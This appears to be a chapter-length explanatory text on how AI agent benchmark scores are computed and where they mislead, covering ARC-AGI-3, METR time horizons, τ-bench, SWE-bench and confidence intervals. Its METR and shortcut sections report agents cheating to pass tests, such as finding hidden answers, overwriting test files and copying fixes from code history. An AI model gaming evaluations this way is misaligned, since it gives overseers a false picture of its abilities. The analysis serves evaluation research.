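In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0. This score is not comparable to Opus 4.8's 20.6 percent, which is the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's results table labels the 72.6 percent as a partial score on the offline set of a version released in August. According to *RSIAgent*, that set has 82 of the 108 tasks, and the Opus 4.8 result comes from all the tasks in a June version. Because the tasks differ, Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 percent is not a fair comparison either.

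Astra's partial score of 72.6 percent can be compared only with scores in the same row of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, has 65.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 has 70.2 percent. Readers can't work out Astra's binary score from its partial score. The binary score would be zero if Astra had earned exactly 72.6 percent on every task, and about 72.6 percent if it had earned either full credit or none on each.

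### How ARC-AGI-3 scores fast and slow runs

The rules of a test also determine what counts as the agent. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The benchmark's score is not a success rate.

Each game has several levels. For every level, the foundation compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with the number taken by a typical person, h, which is the median among first-time players who completed that level. In *VISTA* (2026), whose results come from the official scoring software, the formula for a completed level is

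level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many would score 0.01. But according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation stops an agent at five times the human count to save money, so slower runs score 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, and an agent can reason between them without limit.

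An agent that beats the human baseline can score up to 1.15 on a level. Because of the square, it reaches this maximum with only about 7 percent fewer actions than the person. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the accompanying text gives 115 percent as the maximum.)

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with level 1 given weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. It is separately capped at the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however fast it was. The final score is the average over all games, so it can't exceed 100 percent.

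Each level's score used to be capped at 1.0, so a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100 percent. ARC Prize raised the cap on April 14, 2026, and changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). These changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

Fast levels can now make up for slow ones. An agent might complete all five levels, earn 1.15 on each of the first four, and take about 20 percent more actions than the person on the last, for a level score of 0.7. Its weighted average would be (1.15 × 10 + 0.7 × 5)/15, or 100 percent. Under the old cap it would have been 90 percent. SPL, the navigation score that inspired this one, caps every episode at 1, so fast episodes can't make up for slow ones.

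A score of 100 percent guarantees that the agent completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it also means the AI matched or beat the median human baseline on every level, but the example shows that this isn't strictly true under the new cap.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 games that it keeps from the public. It used two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

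| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, it uses *compaction*, which condenses the earlier part instead of cutting it off.

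The best scores with each harness, 62.7 percent with Standard and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At the same maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent. The effort setting also mattered much more with the Standard harness, where the lowest and highest scores are 45 points apart, than with the Provider Adapter, where they are about three points apart. A researcher who used only one harness could therefore conclude that reasoning effort is decisive in these games or that it hardly matters, depending on the harness.

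In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its products do.

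The foundation originally refused to report scores from special harnesses on its official leaderboard because it worried that people could build their own understanding of the games into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness built by researchers that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. This is a good reason to exclude scores from harnesses tailored to particular games, but a weaker reason to exclude scores from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and supplies no strategy for the games.

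ARC Prize now publishes both results and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what an OpenAI customer would get.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8. Sol's 38.3 percent can't be compared with Astra's 99.9 percent either, because it comes from the public games, which are easier.

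### Attempts that break the rules

Sometimes an agent passes a task by breaking its rules, for example by finding the hidden answers. Testers can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated its result for GPT-5.6 Sol in all three ways, and the results differed more than twentyfold.

METR's headline figure is a *time horizon*, which it derives from success rates. Its tasks are software problems that take people anywhere from minutes to many hours, and agents usually succeed less often on the longer ones. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures that relates the probability of success to the time a person would need. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. One way to write such a curve is

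p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2. A time horizon of ten hours therefore means that the agent is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the agent works for ten hours.

A small change in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 60 percent of eight-hour tasks, the curve through those two points falls to 50 percent at about 13 hours, which is the horizon. If the agent succeeds on 75 percent of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve is flatter and the horizon is 64 hours, about five times as long.

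METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

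Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50 percent. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The omission may also favour the agent. If it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, leaving those attempts out removes likely failures and keeps the successes.

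Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants the work done, since an agent that copied the expected answer has not done it. But this rule can underestimate what the agent can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent gets a passing mark, which is a different ability from doing the work. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure might change under different instructions.

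The results of 11.3 and 270 hours are like the two bounds for disputed episodes. The bounds for the robot policy of Ma and colleagues were 0.03 points apart, so the dispute could be ignored. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are so far apart that the tests alone can't show whether the model was ordinary or far ahead of its rivals. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

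## How can an agent pass a test without doing the task?

The disputed successes of GPT-5.6 Sol came from breaking the rules of METR's tests. Without breaking any rules, an agent can also pass a test it should fail if the task requires too little or the success check is too loose. If the generator in the maze example sometimes places the goal on the starting tile, an agent that never moves solves those mazes. If the success check compares only the agent's column with the goal's column, an agent that stops in the right column but the wrong row also passes.

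### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, named the conditions that these mazes violate. A test has *task validity* if an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the success check records a success if and only if the agent did the task. Together, the two conditions connect an agent's ability to its score:

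ability ⇔ task done ⇔ success recorded

Each condition can fail in two ways. A maze violates task validity if the goal is on the starting tile, because an agent with no skill can reach it, or if there is no route to the goal, because even a perfect agent can't. The column check violates outcome validity by passing agents that never reached the goal. A check with an added, unstated requirement, such as facing north on arrival, would violate it by failing agents that did reach the goal.

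The effect of such errors depends on the success rate itself:

corrected rate = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

Here r is the reported rate, a is the share of recorded successes that the agent didn't earn, and b is the share of recorded failures that should have counted as successes. If both shares are 10 percent, correcting for them lowers a reported rate of 83 percent to 76.4 percent but raises a reported rate of 17 percent to 23.6 percent. The rates move in opposite directions because a strong agent has more recorded successes than failures to correct, and a weak agent has fewer.

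Zhu and colleagues applied a version of this formula to BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. BIRD compares the result of the agent's query with that of a reference query, and about 11.65 percent of the reference queries were wrong. With a and b both set to that figure, the best agent's success rate falls from 74.9 to 69.1 percent, and the weakest agent's rises from 6.3 to 16.5 percent. The weakest agent's increase is hard to believe. A wrong reference query can make a correct query fail, but an agent that almost never writes correct queries would rarely lose passes this way. It is safer to measure a and b separately for each agent.

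The researchers examined ten benchmarks for language-model agents, chosen because they were widely used and covered different abilities. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Because the benchmarks were chosen this way, the counts describe tests that people rely on, but they don't estimate how common these problems are in benchmarks generally.

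### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, contains the clearest failure. In its airline section, the agent chats with a customer played by another language model, looks up bookings in a database and follows a written policy. At the end, the success check compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

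In 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38 percent), the agent is supposed to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that ends the conversation at once passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent, and it scored 38 percent. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, had scored 35 percent.

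A second trivial agent replied with the entire contents of the database and scored 40 percent. It passed one more task than the first agent, or 2 percent of the total, because that task requires the agent to state a piece of information from the database, and the check accepts any reply that contains the required text. In the benchmark's retail section, where few tasks call for a refusal, the two agents scored 6 and 9.6 percent.

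Requiring repeated success makes the comparison worse. Researchers often report τ-bench results as *pass^k*, the share of tasks that an agent passes in every one of k attempts. This is meant to reward reliability, but an agent that never acts gets the same result on every attempt, so the idle agent scores 38 percent for any k. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 language-model agents on the same 50 tasks, which averaged 20.8 percent with k = 5. If their tests scored inaction the same way, the idle agent would have beaten that average by 17 points.

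A real agent may have read the policy, looked up the ticket and refused for the right reason, so 38 points of its score aren't necessarily unearned. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would also be wrong, because a real agent can fail these tasks by giving in to the customer. Testers could instead report refusals separately, or pair each refusal with a similar request that the agent should grant, so that an idle agent would fail one task in each pair.

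Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, since the task requires no knowledge of ticket rules. One could also blame the check, because a silent agent hasn't refused anything. A check that required the agent to explain its refusal would solve both problems, so the distinction matters little here.

A trivial agent takes almost no compute to run, and the researchers recommend reporting its result for every benchmark. On BIRD, an agent that does nothing scores 0 percent, as it should. The scripted agent that exposes counting errors is also useful here, because if it fails a task, either the task is impossible or the check is wrong.

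### Success checks that accept too much

Most faulty checks require some real work from the agent but don't test the result thoroughly enough. In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The check compared each kernel's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The numbers in these inputs varied, but their arrangement in memory and the size of the arrays stayed the same, so a kernel that would fail on arrays of a different size could pass.

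For some tasks, the correct output doesn't depend on the input values. One task asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a kernel that ignored the input values and returned 1/n would pass every random test. To measure the effect of weak tests, Zhu and colleagues asked a language model to write tests that might expose errors, checked them by hand and ran them on kernels produced by an existing automated system. These tests showed that the original check had overestimated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

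WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had smaller errors, which inflated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. Some of its checks pass any reply that contains the expected answer, even if the rest is wrong. A language model used as a judge accepted an empty reply for tasks that have no answer. It also misjudged ordinary answers. When asked for the total time of a walk followed by a drive, one agent gave two durations that add up to 53 minutes. The judge passed this answer, although the reference answer was 63 minutes.

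The researchers also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One check counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, but the command could appear there without having run. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Another task had a shortcut that let agents pass without attacking the application, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Agents had passed that task in trial after trial, and this suspicious pattern led the researchers to the shortcut. The two figures can't simply be added, since they come from different corrections.

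In SWE-bench, agents repair real bugs in open-source software, and tests written by people check the repairs. In one case, the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, couldn't handle missing values. A correct repair discards every point that lacks an x or y value. One agent instead removed missing values from the x and y lists separately, so the lists no longer match when a point lacks only one value. The faulty repair passed because every incomplete point in the test lacked both.

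Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents had passed about 5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug. SWE-bench Verified is a selection whose tests human reviewers had already vetted. (Whether a repair that does fix the bug is good enough to use is a separate matter.)

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not isolate its test files from the agent. An agent could replace them with tests that always pass and score 100 percent without completing a single job. Unlike the 31 points for KernelBench, this figure is an upper limit on the error. It doesn't show how much any particular agent's score was inflated.

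### Checks and tasks that make agents fail

Faulty tests also fail agents that did the work. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the checks looked for particular elements on live websites, which had since changed their layout, addresses or functions. They estimated that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. This is the most an agent could lose from 13 broken tasks out of 46, so most agents probably lost less.

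τ-bench, which gives an idle agent 38 percent, also fails agents unfairly. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed relatively more often. Language models then judged whether the failures were deserved, and the researchers checked the verdicts by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected solution broke the policy that the agent had been told to follow, for instance by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

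Without the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 score of the 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Exactly half of the tasks remained, so the average on the flawed half must have been only 1.6 percent ((40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8). The agents hardly ever passed a flawed task five times in a row, as one would expect if the answer key contradicted the policy.

The 40 percent isn't the agents' true success rate either, because the search looked only for undeserved failures. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. If most of these should end with an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing would still do well on them.

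Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A team at Amazon had checked the same tasks by hand and flagged 24. The flawed share is 40 percent if we count only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged, and 58 percent if we count all 29 that at least one team flagged.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder and to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

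That figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have unfair tests. The 138 problems make up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so at least 16.4 percent of all its problems are flawed. An agent can pass a flawed problem if it happens to write its solution in the form the tests require, or if it remembers that form. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the unfair tests may favour an agent that has memorised the answer over one that works from the problem description.

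### Simulated users

A language model plays each customer in τ-bench and receives private instructions on who the customer is, what they want and what they know. It must reveal information only when the agent asks for it. If the simulated customer gives everything away at the start or ends the conversation early, the agent faces a different task from the one the designers wrote.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much an agent's score depends on the model that plays the user. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, changing only the user model. Across seven user models, the agent's mean score ranged from .644 to .796. On the 50 airline tasks, it succeeded 32 times with one user model and 46 times with another. The agent attempted each task only once with each user model, so chance accounts for some of the difference.

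The results don't support the obvious explanation that some users made the tasks easier by leaking the answers. Jain and Sandhu had a language model grade every conversation against criteria drawn from the user's instructions. The agent scored highest with the most faithful user, which met all its criteria in 86.4 percent of conversations, and lowest with the least faithful, which met them all in 59.9 percent. Early disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases, but it had no consistent effect on the agent's success. When it occurred, the agent passed 4.3 percentage points less often on average but 3.3 points more often in the median comparison.

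The damaging fault was rarer and occurred in 134 cases, where the simulated user abandoned its goal, stopped too soon or accepted an outcome that its instructions ruled out. The agent's pass rate in those cases was 51.5 points lower on average. Bad simulated users therefore seem to have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than they raised it.

A success still means something different when the user volunteers information early. In successful episodes, the agent made about one fewer tool call when this happened. In one telecoms task, the user opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. The agent earned the same mark for less work, and the task tested whether it could use the information but no longer whether it knew to ask for it.

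The agent's score doesn't show whether the user followed its own instructions. GPT-5.5 scored .947 on the telecoms tasks with two of the users, although one user followed its instructions in 73.7 percent of conversations and the other in only 47.4 percent. Across all users and tasks, 24.4 percent of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the user broke at least one instruction.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, found an even higher share. With five existing methods of simulating users, between 48.1 and 60.6 percent of the agent's successes involved some violation by the user. The researchers call these "illusory successes". They also built a simulated user that keeps an explicit list of what it still has to say or do, and updates the list after each message before replying. With this method the share was 33.6 percent.

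The name is stronger than the evidence supports, because any violation counts, whether or not it helped the agent, and a language model decided what was a violation. If the users' faults had mostly made the tasks easier, a more faithful user should have lowered the agent's success rate. With the largest model tested as the user, the new method raised success on the retail tasks from 50.4 to 64.4 percent but lowered it on the airline tasks from 47.2 to 42.4 percent. The faults seem to have hindered the agent on the retail tasks and may have helped it on the airline tasks.

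A simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike a real customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulators underestimated agents' success with real users on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors could cancel out in an average over both kinds of task, making the average look about right.

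Caban proposes that a test's validity can be no higher than the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its judges. If these retain 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, at most 42 percent is left. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and it doesn't give a correction for the success rate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a flawed test can still produce an accurate rate.

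### Finding out why an agent succeeded

A success rate doesn't show how the agent succeeded, so researchers have to examine the record of each episode. Kirgis and colleagues call this *log analysis*. A complete log contains everything the agent received, every action it took and the result, its final submission, and the reasons for the grade.

They recommend that testers first decide which behaviour they are looking for and write a rule for recognising it. People should then check a sample of the rule's labels on episodes that weren't used to write it. Finally, the testers should compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed episodes. If agents look for leaked answers only in episodes they fail, the shortcut can't have raised the success rate.

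Such reading has uncovered errors that a table of passes and failures would not show, some of which raised scores and some of which lowered them. Some web-browsing agents found the benchmark's answers online and copied them. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, an overly strict margin for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 percent. On a cybersecurity test, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10 percent.

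One objection is that logs can run to millions of words, so testers need language models to read them, and these models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their τ-bench results support this only in part. Two models judged the airline tasks, 25 of which the researchers considered flawed. One model found 23 of these but flagged 35 tasks in total, and the other found 24 but flagged 33. Models can therefore reduce how much people need to read, but their raw counts would have overstated the number of flawed tasks by 30–40%.

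Even with better benchmarks, people will probably still need to read logs, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut that a more capable agent will find. τ-bench was already widely used when researchers showed that an agent that did nothing could pass more than a third of its airline tasks.

A suspicious action in a log doesn't prove that a score is inflated. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the test made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent hasn't raised its score if it reads a hidden answer file but submits its own solution, or if it copies the file but earns no credit.

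When a fair comparison exists, the researchers measure the inflation as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

The comparison might come from rerunning the same task without the shortcut. Across the pairs the audit could compare, the gap in score, G, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. These effects are large, but they apply to tasks where the audit had a shortcut to measure, and don't mean that whole benchmarks overstate success by 45 points or more.

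One of their cases shows that what a success tells us depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research problems, asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, is publicly documented. The agent submitted it without any recorded search of its own and received full marks. The answer is correct and would satisfy an engineer who needed a sorting network, but it provides very little evidence that the agent can discover new algorithms.

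The audit covered 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. It found evidence that shortcuts existed and that agents used them in 67.0 percent of Frontier Science logs and 66.7 percent of AutoLab tasks. These percentages don't show how common shortcuts were in the other 13 benchmarks.

An agent that saw the right answer before it replied might have succeeded without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed an experiment called AcquaBench to distinguish successes that depended on seeing the answer from those that would have happened anyway. They gave three small open models questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model got each question in three versions: one with only the normal sources, one with a sentence containing the correct answer planted in a source, and one with the same sentence planted but with a wrong answer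 of a similar type and length.

The version with the wrong answer is needed because any added sentence can change what a model searches for and how it replies. The models' success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct planted answer than with the wrong one, so their success did depend on the planted answer. This difference combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one, so it doesn't measure how much a leak alone would raise a score.

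Leaked answers can also hide real differences between models. The larger of two related models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller with normal sources, but 0.6 points lower when both had access to the correct answer. The 0.6-point difference is too uncertain to show that the smaller model did better in that condition.

Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources, so that neither was enough on its own. The models still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with correct information than with wrong information. But a simple detector, which looked for a single source containing the words of both the question and the model's answer, no longer worked. Given one success that relied on planted information and one honest success, it rated the planted one as more suspicious only 38 percent of the time for one comparison and 14 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

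### Did published scores use the shortcuts?

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that BenchJack, their automated auditing system, achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. A defender of a published score can reply that BenchJack was built to look for flaws that allow this, and that an ordinary agent trying to do the work may never exploit them, so the result doesn't show that any published score was inflated this way.

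The reply is sound but limited, and Shao and colleagues build it into their audit through the three steps they require. It means that the 100 percent score on SWE-Lancer isn't evidence about any real agent. It also limits what we can infer from the idle agent on τ-bench, since nobody submits an idle agent to a leaderboard.

It works less well against lax checks, because an agent can benefit from one without looking for it. The faulty seaborn repair was an honest attempt that happened to pass the tests. The 31-point overestimate on KernelBench came from kernels that a real system had written, and success rates on CVE-Bench fell when the researchers closed a shortcut. In these cases, actual results were inflated.

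Logs also show that at least one published score relied on a shortcut. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a success rate of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the code it was supposed to repair. Counting all of those answers as failures lowers the rate to about 61 percent, though the model might have solved some of these problems without copying.

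None of these studies measures what share of published successes is undeserved. OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, and Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed. The 150 episodes that Dong and colleagues rechecked had all been recorded as failures. Although such samples are useful for finding faults, they are poor for estimating how common those faults are. Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves and say their experiment doesn't measure how often agents come across leaked answers in ordinary tests.

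The reply therefore has to be checked for each score rather than accepted or rejected for benchmarks as a whole. Outsiders can check it only if they have the logs. The leaderboards of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, three benchmarks for agents that write code or use a command line, have begun to publish logs with the results.

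## How much of a reported rate is chance or selection?

Luck affects the result even if the success check is right about every episode. Another 100 mazes from the same generator might give the example agent 79 or 88 successes instead of 83. Luck matters more when testers try several versions of an agent and report the best one, because the version with the best result has often had the most luck.

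### The standard error of a success rate

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. Its formula follows from the definition of S, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, S² always equals S, so the variance of a single episode is

Var(S) = E[S²] − E[S]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of n independent episodes add up to n · p(1 − p). Dividing the number of successes by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

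SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent succeeds in 83 of 100 episodes, the standard error of its success rate is about 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, called the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, which here gives a range of about 76 to 90 percent. If many laboratories ran the same test and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

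The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that runs ten simulated episodes per robot task, gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for a single task when the true success rate is near 50 percent. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about individual tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

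The normal interval fails near 0 and 100 percent. For 19 successes in 20 episodes, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 points, and the interval runs from about 85 to 105 percent, past the maximum possible success rate of 100 percent.

The normal interval wrongly applies the standard error calculated at the measured rate of 95 percent to every possible true rate. If the true rate is 80 percent, the standard error over 20 episodes is 8.9 points, almost twice the value at 95 percent. A result of 95 percent is then only 1.7 standard errors above the true rate, so 80 percent remains plausible even though the normal interval excludes it. The standard error shrinks to zero as the true rate approaches 100 percent.

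The Wilson interval corrects this by using the standard error that belongs to each possible true rate. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the result. Solving for the two endpoints gives the formula that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its robot experiments, where p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

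For 19 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 76 to 99 percent. It extends much further below the observed 95 percent than above it, and it can't go past 100.

Some robotics groups show a Bayesian distribution instead. They treat every true rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then update on the results. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) gives the resulting distribution for s successes in n episodes as Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). For 19 of 20, the middle 95 percent also runs from about 76 to 99 percent, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

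### What a perfect score proves

If an agent succeeds in all 20 of 20 episodes, its measured success rate p is 1, so p(1 − p) is zero and the normal-approximation confidence interval has no width. The interval contains only a 100% success rate, which would mean that the agent never fails.

A direct calculation gives a more sensible answer. If the agent's true failure rate is q, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

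(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9 percent

An agent that fails about one time in seven could therefore have produced the perfect score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2 percent on the success rate instead of 86.1 percent, because it uses a two-sided interval with a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. The calculation above puts the whole 5 percent at one end.

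The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

When an agent has no failures in n test episodes, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. For 20 episodes, the rule gives 15 percent, a little above the exact figure. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100 episodes, testers need about 300 episodes without a failure.

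Ma and colleagues' robot policy succeeded in all 500 episodes on the Object tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. By the rule of three, its failure rate on episodes of the same kind is probably below 0.6 percent. On 2,518 altered versions of these tasks, the same policy failed 16.6 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because the bound accounts only for chance variation between episodes run under the same conditions.

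### What counts as an independent episode

The formulas apply only to independent episodes, and repeated episodes often aren't independent. Suppose a robot tries to pick up five unfamiliar objects, 20 times each, and always succeeds with four of them and never with the fifth. Treating the 100 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 71 to 87 percent. But the attempts are weak evidence about a sixth object, because only five objects were sampled. Four successes in five objects give an interval of about 38 to 96 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, likewise says that the number of objects is what matters when judging claims of success with unseen objects.

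*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tested each robot policy three times on each of 2,000 starting scenes. It correctly averaged the three results for each scene before calculating intervals, because 6,000 episodes from 2,000 scenes contain less information than 6,000 episodes from different scenes would.

Trials on real robots can also depend on one another. *Physical AI* notes that they can share a set-up, an operator or a continuous stretch of operation. A camera that slips in the morning may spoil every trial until someone notices.

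### Luck in training

Another source of chance is the training seed. If a laboratory trains K agents with the same method and tests each on n episodes, the variance of their average success rate is

σ²/K + w/(K · n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the agents. More episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose a method produces agents with an average true rate of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes w equal to 0.20. The typical error in the estimate of the method's average is then:

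| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One agent, 1,000 episodes | 10.1 points |
| One agent, 1,000,000 episodes | 10.0 points |
| Ten agents, 100 episodes each | 3.5 points |

A thousand episodes describe one agent precisely and the method poorly. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. A company that intends to use one particular agent needs to know how well that agent works and can ignore the agents that other seeds would have produced. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better needs several of them. (Another seed can even give an agent a different goal, which a success rate on the usual levels may not reveal.)

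The same interval can therefore mean different things. Three successes in ten give an interval from 11 to 60 percent, whether the ten are training trials or test episodes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* counts successes over ten separate training trials, each of which generates and trains a new policy, so its interval describes how often the procedure produces a working policy. *HAF-VLA* (2026), which tests controllers for humanoid robots, counts successes over ten real-robot episodes per method and task, so its interval describes how often an already trained policy completes the task.

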